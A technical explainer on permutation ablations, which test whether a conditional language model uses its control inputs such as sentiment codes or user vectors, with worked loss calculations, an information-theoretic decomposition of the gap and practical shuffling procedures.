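# Permutation Ablations: Testing Whether a Conditional Language Model Uses Its Control Inputs

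## Conditional language models and why they may ignore a control input

A permutation ablation tests whether a language model uses information it receives alongside the text, such as the sentiment a review should have or the writer's identity. The tester pairs each text with the information that belongs to a different text and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The test is needed because a model can ignore this information and still produce fluent text that seems suitable.

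A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far, which make up the prefix. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. A conditional language model works the same way with one more thing to go on. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a text as

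$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is the prefix, and $c$ is the control input, the extra variable that the model receives alongside the text. Without $c$, the formula describes an ordinary language model. The formula doesn't require the model to use $c$, since a model that gives the same probabilities for every value of $c$ also satisfies it.

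### How the control input enters the model

The simplest way to condition a language model is to put the control input at the start of the sequence as text. CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, was trained on sequences that each began with a code for their source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The model can use the code to predict later tokens, as it can any earlier word. In the published samples, the prompt "A knife" leads to a frightened woman and a spider under the Horror code, and to a satisfied customer with a four-star rating under the Reviews code. To control sentiment, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) used CTRL's codes "Reviews Rating: 5.0" for positive text and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" for negative text. These codes also confine the output to reviews, so they are of little help to someone who wants a cheerful news story.

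A learned embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents one value of the control input and is trained along with the rest of the model. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, gave each sentiment value such a vector and joined it to the word vector at every step. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector and fed it in at every step of that user's reply. The users were not labelled by age, region or dialect. Their vectors started out random, and training adjusted them to help predict what each user wrote. *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* (2025) describes two ways to place a user identifier before the input, either as a string that the model splits into tokens or as a learned vector.

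Cross-attention supplies the control input as a set of vectors separate from the text sequence. At chosen layers, each text position takes a weighted average of those vectors, with weights that depend on the position's current state, and adds the result to that state. *User-LLM* (2024) feeds user embeddings to a language model this way. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compresses six items of a user's history into eight vectors and supplies them both at the front of the input and through cross-attention. By default, it sets the output weights of the cross-attention branch to zero before training, so the branch has no effect unless training changes those weights. In *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the text positions can draw on the control vectors but cannot alter them. All of these routes give the model access to the control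 input, but whether it learns to use that input has to be measured.

### Loss, perplexity and held-out data

The usual measure of prediction quality is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigns to a text. The loss is in nats when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

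Suppose a negative review continues "The film was" with the three tokens "slow and dull". The probabilities below are invented. One column shows a model's probabilities given the matched input, which is the one that belongs to the text ("negative"), and another shows the same model's probabilities given the input "positive".

| Token | Probability, matched input | Negative log | Probability, wrong input | Negative log |
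|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| dull | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.535 | | 1.997 |
| Perplexity | | 4.64 | | 7.37 |

The wrong input raises the loss by 0.46 nats per token, and all of the increase comes from "slow". The word "and" is equally likely in praise and in complaint. When the model predicts "dull", the prefix already contains "slow", so the sentiment label adds no further information.

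These measurements need held-out data, meaning texts that the model did not see in training, because a model can have a low loss on a text it has memorised. If the model learns a vector for each user, the held-out texts must come from users in the training data, since a new user has no vector. The Twitter model was therefore trained on six months of conversations from the start of 2012 and tested on conversations from the same users over the following three months. On the development part of this later data, adding speaker vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2, a reduction in loss of about 0.11 nats per token.

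Long documents raise a practical point, since they may not fit into the model at once. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a method for detecting machine-written text, moves a window along the document and counts each token exactly once. (It also compares perplexity before and after shuffling, but there it is the text that gets shuffled, which tests something else.)

### Why suitable output is weak evidence

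Explainable recommendation systems write a sentence telling a user why a hotel or a film might suit them, and one such model clearly ignored its control inputs. In *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation*, Li, Zhang and Chen (2021) gave a standard Transformer a user identifier and an item identifier as if they were words. It wrote practically the same sentence for everyone. The share of distinct sentences in its output was 0.01 on Yelp restaurant reviews and 0.00 on data from Amazon and TripAdvisor. Li, Zhang and Chen argue that each identifier appears far less often than ordinary words, so the model treats it much like an unknown word and relies instead on the marker that opens the sentence.

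The usual quality scores barely showed that the Transformer was writing one sentence for thousands of users. On TripAdvisor it scored 15.9 on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference sentence, against 16.5 for the repaired model that the paper proposes. On ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, it scored higher than the repaired model, 2.34 to 2.09. The Transformer was further behind on BLEU-1, another overlap score (12.8 against 16.0), but that gap alone would suggest only that it was somewhat worse. Hotel reviews resemble one another, so a safe sentence about clean rooms overlaps with many of them.

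Output can also match the requested attribute for reasons that have nothing to do with the control input. Often the prefix has already given the attribute away. Castillo and colleagues set this out for a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model that is never told the source of a text has to guess it from the prefix. If $w$ is the probability it gives to Reddit after reading the prefix, its prediction for the next token is a weighted average:

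$$p_{\text{next}} = w \, p_{\text{Reddit}} + (1 - w) \, p_{\text{Wikipedia}}$$

Here $p_{\text{Reddit}}$ and $p_{\text{Wikipedia}}$ are the predictions the model would make from the same prefix if it were given the source. After a few sentences of obvious Reddit prose, nearly all the weight is on Reddit, and the model predicts almost as if it had the label. A real label then adds very little, so training does little to make the model use it. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in text generated from artificial grammars. Training with labels in front of the text improved later performance when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer what it needed from the words. Castillo and colleagues address the problem by splicing segments of text together in their training data, so that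 the prefix predicts less of what follows and the control signal predicts more.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports figures that show how far the prefix can determine the sentiment of a continuation. It sorts prompts by how GPT-2, a model with no sentiment control, tends to continue them, then uses a classifier to count the positive continuations. It also runs CTRL on the same prompts.

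| Model and request | Positive prompts | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no request | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| CTRL, positive code | not reported | 62% | 19% |
| CTRL, negative code | 79% | 38% | not reported |

The extremes in the GPT-2 row follow from the way the prompts were chosen. Testing "positive control" on the positive prompts alone would therefore give a score of 99% to a model that has no control input. On those same prompts, CTRL still produced 79% positive continuations when it was set to generate negative text.

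Base rates can also make a model that ignores its control input appear to follow it, even when the prefix gives no clue. If four in five reviews in a corpus are positive, a model that ignores its sentiment code will be on target about 80% of the time when the request is for a positive review. Even with the fifteen categories in Romanova and colleagues' news task, a system that always names the most common one is right 47.6% of the time.

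Measurements of whether outputs are "on target" are also not very reliable. Papers on controlled generation commonly report the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the requested class. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reran a dozen systems on shared data, averaging over three classifiers for sentiment and for topic, and found that most did worse than their original papers had reported. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the text has the attribute, not that the control input caused it.

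### Three questions that are easy to run together

The first question is whether the output depends on the control input at all. To test this, one holds the model and the prefix fixed, changes only the control input, and checks whether the probabilities or the text change. CTRL passes this test on the neutral prompts, where swapping one rating code for the other lowers the share of positive text from 62% to 38%. A change counts as dependence even if it makes the output worse.

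Showing that the input improves prediction, and not only that the model depends on it, requires a comparison with a model trained without it. The fall in perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2 on Twitter is evidence of this kind. Dependence can overstate the benefit, because a model trained with an input may rely on it for information it could have learned to get elsewhere. When Romanova and colleagues hid the user's history from a model trained with histories, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points, but a model trained without histories was only 2.3 points less accurate than the model that had them.

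Users mostly care about steerability, which is how far changing the control input changes the generated text in the intended way. Steerability requires the output to depend on the control input, but that dependence is far from sufficient. CTRL's output clearly depends on its sentiment codes, yet users who want a positive continuation of a negative prompt get one only about a fifth of the time. Better prediction doesn't guarantee steerability either. A speaker vector could lower perplexity by making the speaker's favourite punctuation more likely, without making the generated text sound like that person.

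### What the permutation ablation does

A permutation ablation first measures a trained model's loss on a set of held-out texts, each with its matched control input. It then shuffles the same control inputs among the texts, so that each text gets one from a donor, another example or user in the set, and measures the loss again without retraining the model. The difference between the two losses is the permutation gap. For the film review above alone, with a positive review as its donor, the gap would be 0.46 nats per token.

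The permutation test addresses whether the model depends on its control input. The texts and the model are the same in both runs, so a rise in loss beyond chance must come from the changed pairing of texts and inputs. A formal definition of the model's reliance on its input can start from that difference in loss. The test is only partly informative about prediction, because it compares the right input with another text's input rather than with no input. It is even less informative about steerability, because it scores texts written by people rather than texts generated by the model. However, the model generates from the same probabilities that the test examines, so if those never change with the control input, no setting of the input will steer the text.

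The idea is older than neural text generation. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, used it to find out which variables affect the predictions of a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the examples. For each tree, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among the examples the tree had not trained on, ran them through the tree, and recorded how much the forest's error rose. In one data set, the task was to predict the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest that used only this vote did about as well as one that used all 16.

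In Breiman's diabetes data, a forest could depend heavily on a variable that added little accuracy. Shuffling the eighth variable raised error more than shuffling any other except the second. But a forest given only the second variable had an error of 29.7%, and adding the eighth lowered it only to 29.4%, because the two carry some of the same information. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) define the measure for any model as the loss after shuffling minus the loss before. They object that shuffling related variables tests the model on cases unlike any it was trained on, such as pregnant men. A language model's prefix and control input are usually related, so shuffling the control input can cause the same problem.

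Early work on attribute-conditioned text generation used the same reasoning. Ficler and Goldberg replaced the correct value of an attribute with its opposite, such as positive sentiment with negative, and checked whether perplexity rose before they examined any generated sentences.

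## What the rise in loss after shuffling measures

Ficler and Goldberg only needed to see whether perplexity rose when they gave their model the opposite attribute. Anyone who reports how far it rose also has to explain what the size of the rise means. A gap of 0.4 nats per token, for example, usually overstates how much the control input contributes to prediction, because part of the gap arises from the wrong input making predictions worse than they would be with no input.

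### Switched loss and model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the measure for any prediction model. Take two independent examples, $a$ and $b$. Predict the outcome of $b$ from everything that belongs to $b$, except that the variable of interest comes from $a$. The expected loss is what they call the "switched" loss. For a conditional language model, example $a$ is the donor, and the switched loss is

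$$e_{\text{switch}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\text{text}_b \mid \text{prefix}_b,\ \text{control input}_a)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on one text. Dividing by the ordinary expected loss, $e_{\text{orig}}$, in which the control input also comes from $b$, gives the model reliance:

$$\text{model reliance} = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}}$$

A model reliance of 2 means the loss doubles when the variable is scrambled, and 1 means the loss doesn't change.

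The donor is always a different example, but it may happen to have the same value of the control input. This matters a good deal when there are few values, as a small invented corpus shows. Half its reviews are positive and half negative, and each consists of one word, "good" or "bad", which agrees with the sentiment 80% of the time. A perfect model of this corpus gives the agreeing word a probability of 0.8 and the other word 0.2. With matched labels its loss is

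$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.500$$

If every label is the opposite of the true one, the two probabilities change places and the loss is

$$-0.8 \ln 0.2 - 0.2 \ln 0.8 = 1.332$$

A random donor has the right sentiment half the time, so the switched loss is the average of these two figures, 0.916. A separate model that never receives a label can do no better than to give each word a probability of one half.

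| Control input | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| None (separate model) | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| From a random donor | 0.916 | 2.50 |
| Always the opposite label | 1.332 | 3.79 |

The model reliance is 0.916 / 0.500, or 1.83, and the permutation gap is 0.416 nats. Flipping every label, as Ficler and Goldberg did, raises the loss by exactly twice as much, because a random donor has the same label as the original half the time. Results from flipped and shuffled labels are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

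### Why language-model work subtracts the losses

Fisher and colleagues use a ratio so that results are comparable across problems whose outcomes have different scales. They also consider the difference, $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$. They find it harder to interpret, but its sampling distribution is simpler to work out, and it is more stable when the original loss is close to zero.

For language models the difference is easy to interpret too. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the exponential of a difference in loss is a ratio of perplexities:

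$$\exp(\text{loss}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{loss}_{\text{matched}}) = \frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{shuffled}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{matched}}}$$

In the invented corpus, 0.416 nats corresponds to a ratio of 2.50 / 1.65, or 1.52. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) examines how an LSTM, an older type of neural language model, uses the preceding words. It compares differences in loss because a given difference means the same percentage rise in perplexity for any model, whatever its initial perplexity. Deleting the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from all but the last five tokens of the context raised perplexity by about 65%, a difference of 0.50 nats.

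A ratio of losses lacks this property. Suppose every word in the invented corpus came in ten equally likely spellings unrelated to sentiment. Both losses would rise by $\ln 10$, or 2.303 nats. The model would use the label exactly as before and the gap would still be 0.416, but model reliance would fall from 1.83 to 1.15. Real text contains many choices unrelated to the control input, so the ratio partly measures how unpredictable the corpus is.

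The difference also works for a single word. *Learning from Context* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the oven". If a model gives "oven" a probability of 20% after the original context and 10% after the earlier words have been put in random order, the original order is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. (That test shuffles words within the context, not control inputs between texts, but the arithmetic is the same.)

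The average per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If a tokenizer split each word of the invented corpus in two, and the first half always determined the second, the gap per token would fall to 0.208 nats. The total gap per review would not change, so two models with different tokenizers should be compared on the total.

### A model that ignores its input has a gap of exactly zero

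Let $q$ stand for the model's probabilities. Suppose the model ignores its control input, so that $q(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$ is the same for every value of $c$. For a text of $n$ tokens with matched input $c$ and donor input $c'$, the rise in loss is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c) - \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c') \right]$$

The two logarithms in each bracket are equal, so every bracket is zero and so is the sum. The gap is therefore zero on every example, not just on average, regardless of how good the model is or how the tester chose the donor.

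If the loss on even one text changes when only the control input changes, the model depends on that input, unless the change is just numerical noise. A computer may round slightly differently from one run to the next, and scoring the matched pairs twice shows how large that noise is.

A model can depend on its control input even when the average gap is zero. If each control input is a random number unrelated to the text or the prefix, shuffled pairs follow the same distribution as matched pairs. The expected gap is then zero for any model, even one whose predictions change greatly with the number. Shuffling would raise that model's loss on some texts and lower it on others, and these changes would cancel on average. The differences on individual texts are therefore better evidence than their mean of whether the model depends on the control input at all.

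### What the gap contains when the model is perfect

A perfect model is one whose probabilities are the true ones, $p$. Let $X$ be the text to predict, $B$ the prefix, $C$ the matched control input and $C'$ the input of an independent donor. For one text, the rise in total loss is the logarithm of $p(x \mid b, c) / p(x \mid b, c')$. Inserting $p(x \mid b)$, the prediction of a perfect model that never sees a control input, splits it in two:

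$$\log \frac{p(x \mid b, c)}{p(x \mid b, c')} = \log \frac{p(x \mid b, c)}{p(x \mid b)} + \log \frac{p(x \mid b)}{p(x \mid b, c')}$$

The average of $\log p(x \mid b, c)/p(x \mid b)$ over texts and donors is the conditional mutual information $I(X;C \mid B)$. This is how much the control input lowers a perfect model's loss when the model already has the prefix.

The other part depends on the donor. Because the donor is independent of the text, $X$ still follows $p(X \mid B)$ once the prefix is known, whatever $C'$ happens to be. The average is then a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the data follow another. It is the cost of being misled by the donor's input. Together:

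$$\text{gap} = I(X;C \mid B) + \mathbb{E}\, \text{KL}\big(p(X \mid B) \,\|\, p(X \mid B, C')\big)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the gap per token. (The formula needs $p(X \mid B, C')$ to exist, and it doesn't for a prefix and donor input that never occur together.)

For a perfect model, the rise in loss after shuffling is at least as large as the reduction in loss from having the input, because the two differ by a KL divergence, which is never negative. In the invented corpus, having the correct label lowers the loss by 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, and a shuffled label raises it by 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223 nats over having no label. The total rise is 0.416 nats, more than twice the reduction from having the correct label.

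The rise in loss for the film review "slow and dull" can be divided in the same way. The label "positive" raised the review's total loss by 1.386 nats, all of it on "slow", whose probability fell from 0.20 to 0.05. If the two sentiments are equally common and "The film was" gives no hint of either, a model without a label would give "slow" the average of these two probabilities, 0.125. Compared with having no label, the right label lowers the loss by $\ln(0.20/0.125)$, or 0.470 nats, and the wrong one raises it by $\ln(0.125/0.05)$, or 0.916 nats. Harm from the wrong label therefore accounts for about two thirds of the rise.

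When there is no prefix, this extra loss is called lautum information, a term Palomar and Verdú (2008) introduced in *Lautum Information* by spelling "mutual" backwards. They explain it with a gambler who bets repeatedly on a horse race using a tip. If the tip is relevant, mutual information is the increase in the growth rate of the gambler's wealth from making the best use of it. If the tip is irrelevant but the gambler bets as though it were relevant, lautum information is the decrease in growth rate compared with ignoring it. A shuffled control input is like the irrelevant tip. *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm* (2024) calls the sum of mutual and lautum information the symmetrized KL information, which is exactly the perfect model's gap when there is no prefix.

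### How much the gap overstates

With squared error, the usual loss for predicting a number, the overstatement is sometimes a constant factor. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) shows that when the input variables are independent of one another, the standard permutation measure converges to exactly twice the explained variance lost by removing a variable. When the variables are dependent, the limit has three parts. The first is the explained variance lost. The second is similar but does not account for the overlap between the variable and the others, so it can be large for a variable that is nearly redundant. The third grows with the dependence between variables, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it.

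Halving the gap gives a reasonable estimate of how much the control input helps only when the input has a weak effect. If the word in the invented corpus agreed with the sentiment 55% of the time, the true label would lower the average loss by about 0.005 nats compared with having no label, and a shuffled label would raise it by about the same amount. The gap would then be almost exactly double the benefit of the true label. At 99% agreement, the true label would lower the loss by 0.637 nats and a shuffled label would raise it by 1.614, so the gap would be three and a half times the benefit. At 100%, the increase from shuffling would be infinite, because a perfect model gives the word that contradicts the label a probability of zero.

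*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes another infinite gap. Two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome to predict is whether they differ. A perfect model that sees both coins has a loss of zero. If one coin's result comes from a donor, the model is still certain but wrong half the time, so its expected loss is infinite. If one coin is the prefix and the other is the control input, the control input alone carries no information about the outcome, but the two together determine it. The decomposition therefore uses mutual information conditional on the prefix, which gives the control input a worth of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, even though the gap is infinite.

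Lautum information is not always the larger part of the gap. Palomar and Verdú prove that it is at least as large as mutual information for a binary symmetric channel, in which a single yes-or-no signal arrives with a fixed chance of error. The invented corpus has this structure. But they also give a joint distribution for which lautum information is smaller. In general, then, mutual information can't be recovered from the gap alone and has to be measured separately.

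### The price of ignoring the input, and the effect of length

Castillo and colleagues isolate the worth in Proposition 1, which is about their own architecture, where a decoder (the part that predicts text) receives control signals through a separate channel. They write $Y$ for a segment of $L$ tokens ($X$ above), $F$ for the control signal ($C$ above) and $C$ for the preceding context ($B$ above). The proposition starts from the fact that any model's expected loss on a segment is the uncertainty that remains given the context and the signal, $H(Y \mid C, F)$, plus a KL divergence for the model's errors. The lowest possible loss per token is therefore $H(Y \mid C, F)/L$.

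If the decoder's predictions do not depend on the signal, the same argument gives a higher floor, $H(Y \mid C)/L$. The difference between the floors is

$$\frac{1}{L}\big(H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)\big) = \frac{1}{L} I(Y;F \mid C)$$

A decoder that ignores the channel thus has a loss at least $I(Y;F \mid C)/L$ nats per token higher than that of the best decoder that reads it. In the invented corpus, where $L$ is 1, this minimum is 0.193 nats. It doesn't include any loss from being misled, since neither decoder receives a wrong signal.

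The proposition also gives a second way to prove dependence, because the loss can fall below $H(Y \mid C)/L$ only if the predictions depend on the signal. But nobody knows $H(Y \mid C)$ for real text, and shuffling the inputs is much easier.

Castillo and colleagues express the information that a control input provides about a segment as a sum over its tokens. Each term is the information the input adds about one token, given the context and all earlier tokens in the segment. For a sentiment label, most of that information comes early in the review, before the words have revealed the sentiment. The total cannot exceed the entropy of the control input, which is 0.693 nats for two equally common sentiments, however long the text is. This limit does not apply to the loss added when a wrong input misleads the model.

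The table below extends the invented corpus to longer reviews. Each word still agrees with the sentiment 80% of the time, and the words are independent of each other given the sentiment. The model is still perfect. All figures are in nats per word.

| Words in review | Worth of the label | Cost of being misled | Permutation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.416 |
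| 10 | 0.065 | 0.351 | 0.416 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.409 | 0.416 |

As the review gets longer, the rise in loss after shuffling stays the same, while the label's contribution falls almost to zero. At 100 words, the rise is sixty times what the label contributes. A model without a label can soon infer the sentiment from the words. The perfect model with a label doesn't do this, because in this corpus the earlier words add no information once the true label is known. When the label is wrong, the model therefore keeps predicting from the wrong sentiment until the end of the review.

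Real reviews are less tidy, and a real model may well discount a label that contradicts the prefix. Still, the rise in loss after shuffling is most likely to be mistaken for a contribution to prediction when a long text has a simple label. A control input that carries more information can contribute more to prediction. For example, Castillo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model has 844 possible control features and receives a new selection for each segment of about 256 tokens.

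Features that greatly lower the loss in training may not do so when the model is used. In that model's training data, the features of a segment are computed from the segment itself, so they carry information about words that aren't yet in the context. When the model generates text without outside control, it predicts the features from the context. As the paper points out, those predictions add no information beyond the context, so conditioning on them doesn't lower the loss. The model still depends on the features after training, though, and steering requires that dependence.

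### Adding the terms for an imperfect model

For a model with probabilities $q$ that differ from the true ones, the gap becomes

$$I(X;C \mid B) + \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(p(X \mid B) \,\|\, q(X \mid B, C')\big) - \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(p(X \mid B, C) \,\|\, q(X \mid B, C)\big)$$

The penalty for a mismatched input now depends on what this model predicts from the donor's input. The last term subtracts the model's errors on matched inputs, because shuffling adds less loss when the model already predicts poorly. If the model ignores its input, the three terms cancel, which agrees with the proof above. If the model is imperfect, the gap can be smaller than the worth of the input, or even negative.

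The one-word corpus shows how much this matters. Suppose a model gives the word that agrees with the label a probability of $r$, whatever the true figure is. That word turns up 80% of the time with matched labels and 50% of the time with a random donor's, so the gap is

$$0.3 \ln \frac{r}{1-r}$$

| Probability given to the agreeing word | Perplexity, matched | Perplexity, shuffled | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
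| 0.20 | 3.79 | 2.50 | −0.416 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.81 | 2.04 | 0.122 |
| 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.18 | 0.254 |
| 0.80 | 1.65 | 2.50 | 0.416 |
| 0.88 | 1.69 | 3.08 | 0.598 |
| 0.99 | 2.53 | 10.05 | 1.379 |

The model at 0.99 depends heavily on its control input and has by far the largest gap, so a tester who saw only the gap would have ranked it first. Yet its matched perplexity is 2.53, worse than the 2.00 it would get by ignoring the label. The model at 0.60 uses the label too little, and its gap of 0.122 is below the 0.193 by which the label could reduce the loss.

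The models at 0.70 and 0.88 predict equally well with matched labels, but one has more than twice the gap of the other. Fisher and colleagues point out that prediction models in general can have nearly the same accuracy yet rely on a variable to very different degrees. They recommend finding the highest and lowest reliance among all models that predict well, though they regard that computation as an open problem for neural networks. A permutation gap therefore measures how much one trained model relies on its labels, and is weaker evidence about the corpus than it may seem.

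Training conditions also affect the gap. Khandelwal and colleagues call the losses they measure after disturbing the context upper bounds, because a model trained on disturbed contexts would probably have a lower loss on them. Suppose a tenth of the labels in the invented corpus were wrong during training. A model that fit this data as well as possible would give the agreeing word a probability of 0.74. Tested with correct labels, it would have a perplexity of 1.67, only slightly worse than the 1.65 of a model trained on correct labels, but its gap would be 0.314 nats instead of 0.416.

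The model in the top row of the table has learned the label backwards. Its model reliance is 0.69, and shuffling lowers its loss because reading a random label backwards gives the right answer more often than reading the true label backwards. Fisher and colleagues argue that such a model is usually a poor choice even among models of its own kind. If reliance changes smoothly with the model's parameters, some model between the backward one and the best one has a reliance of exactly 1. If the loss is also convex in the parameters, that model predicts at least as well as the backward one. In the table it is the model at 0.50, which has a perplexity of 2.00, compared with 3.79 for the backward model. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so a language model can have a negative gap. If one does, the first thing to check is whether the labels were encoded the same way in training and testing.

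## How to shuffle the input and test the result

The formulas so far average over all possible texts and donors. A tester has only a few hundred or a few thousand held-out texts and must choose how to pair them with donors. This choice can change the permutation gap severalfold for the same model, so anyone who reports a gap should also report how they did the shuffling.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the trained model and turn off anything random in it, such as dropout, which disables parts of a network at random during training. A model that trains again on shuffled inputs can learn to do without them, and the comparison would then involve two models.
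2. Choose the unit to shuffle, which may be a single example, a whole document or a user.
3. Draw a donor for each unit, and give the unit the donor's control input.
4. Score the same target tokens twice after the same prefix, once with the matched input and once with the donor's.
5. For each text, subtract the matched loss from the shuffled loss. The average of these differences is the permutation gap.
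6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new donors, and save the text, the user and the donor alongside every score.

When the control input in step 4 is text, such as the code "Reviews Rating: 5.0", its tokens must not count towards the loss, because some codes are harder to predict than others. A long user history can also push the start of the prefix out of the model's window. If the donor's history is longer than the matched one, less of the prefix then fits in the second run, and that alone may raise the loss. Reserving a fixed number of positions for the control input prevents this.

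Comparing the matched and shuffled losses on each text removes most of the noise, because texts usually differ in difficulty much more than the control input changes their loss. Suppose the loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, while the differences between matched and shuffled losses on the same text have a standard deviation of only 0.14. If the tester scored 400 texts with matched inputs and 400 other texts with shuffled ones, the standard error of the gap would be 0.035 nats. Using the same 400 texts in both runs reduces it to 0.007, which is small enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.03 nats.

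### Examples, documents and users

The unit to shuffle should normally be the largest one over which the control input stays the same. If a tester cuts a long review into ten windows and shuffles the labels among windows, some may receive a label from the same review and so keep the label they had. A learned user vector stays the same across a user's texts, so the tester should choose one donor per user and apply that donor's vector to all of the user's texts. Romanova and colleagues shuffle this way among 323 users, who have about five test items each. In Castillo and colleagues' model, the control features change with every segment, so the segment is the natural unit.

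A plain random shuffle leaves one unit in its own place on average, whatever the number of units, because each of $n$ units has a $1/n$ chance of staying put. This lowers the average gap by 0.3% with 323 users and by 10% with ten. A derangement, which is a shuffle that leaves no unit in place, avoids the problem. Romanova and colleagues' program shuffles the users, checks whether anyone has kept their own history, and shuffles again if so, up to a hundred times. About 37% of random shuffles of a long list are derangements, so two or three attempts are usually enough. If all hundred attempts failed, the program would move every history along by one user, but it never had to. The study uses the same assignment of donors for every trained model, so differences between the models can't come from different donors.

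Shifting every control input down one row is also a derangement, but a bad one if the file is sorted by author, because most texts would then receive an input from another text by the same author.

### Scoring every pair

Fisher and colleagues go further than a derangement by averaging the loss over every pairing of a text with another text's input. They leave out the original pairings, which would bias the estimate of the switched loss. For 1,605 texts, this takes about 2.6 million scorings, whereas Breiman's method uses a single random shuffle. They also propose dividing the sample into two halves and exchanging inputs between them, which needs no more scorings than one shuffle and is still unbiased. The tester should randomize the order of the texts before dividing them, or the halves may differ in date or subject.

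When the control input has only a few possible values, the tester can score each text once under each value and save the losses. A two-valued sentiment label requires two scorings per text. Any later shuffle only requires looking up the saved losses, so running a thousand shuffles takes hardly more computation than running one.

### Labels that survive the shuffle

A donor's label may be the same as the text's own. If the values of an attribute have shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ in the test set, a text with value $k$ draws the same value again with probability $p_k$. The share of texts whose label doesn't change is therefore about

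$$\sum_k p_k^2$$

Shuffling a binary attribute leaves some texts with the same value they had before. The expected share is 50% if the two values are equally common, but if 90% of reviews are positive, it is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. Each of these texts contributes a difference of zero, which lowers the average.

A derangement of the rows barely helps, because it only prevents a text from being its own donor. For 1,000 reviews split evenly between two labels, it lowers the share of unchanged labels from 50% to 49.95%. The table shows the effect on the one-word corpus from the previous section. Every row uses the same perfect model, and a wrong label always raises its loss by 0.832 nats.

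| Positive / negative | Labels unchanged | Permutation gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 0.416 |
| 70 / 30 | 58% | 0.349 |
| 90 / 10 | 82% | 0.150 |
| 99 / 1 | 98% | 0.016 |

Dividing the gap by the share of labels that changed gives 0.832 nats in every row, the average rise among the texts that received a different label. Without this adjustment, someone comparing the first and last rows might conclude that one model uses its label and the other almost ignores it. The simplest remedy is to report the adjusted gap next to the ordinary one, along with the share of labels that didn't change.

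Another remedy is to change every label, but a permutation can't do this when one label covers more than half the corpus. With 900 positive and 100 negative reviews, only 100 positive reviews can receive a negative label, so at most 200 reviews can change labels. Flipping every label, as Ficler and Goldberg did, works for any binary attribute but gives more weight to the more common value. In this corpus, nine tenths of the flipped reviews are positive, whereas the reviews that change labels in a shuffle are always half positive and half negative. The two averages differ if a wrong label hurts the model's performance more on one kind of review than on the other.

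The same problem occurs with user identifiers when the tester shuffles texts individually. If one person wrote 30% of the texts, that person's texts keep the right identifier about 30% of the time. A derangement of users solves this by giving all of a person's texts another user's identifier.

### One attribute or all of them

Many models receive several attributes at once, such as sentiment, length and topic. The tester can shuffle one attribute and leave the others matched, which shows how much the model depends on that attribute while the others are still correct. The tester can also move a donor's whole set of attributes together, which shows whether the model depends on any of them. Fisher and colleagues' definition covers both tests, since their variable of interest may be a group of variables.

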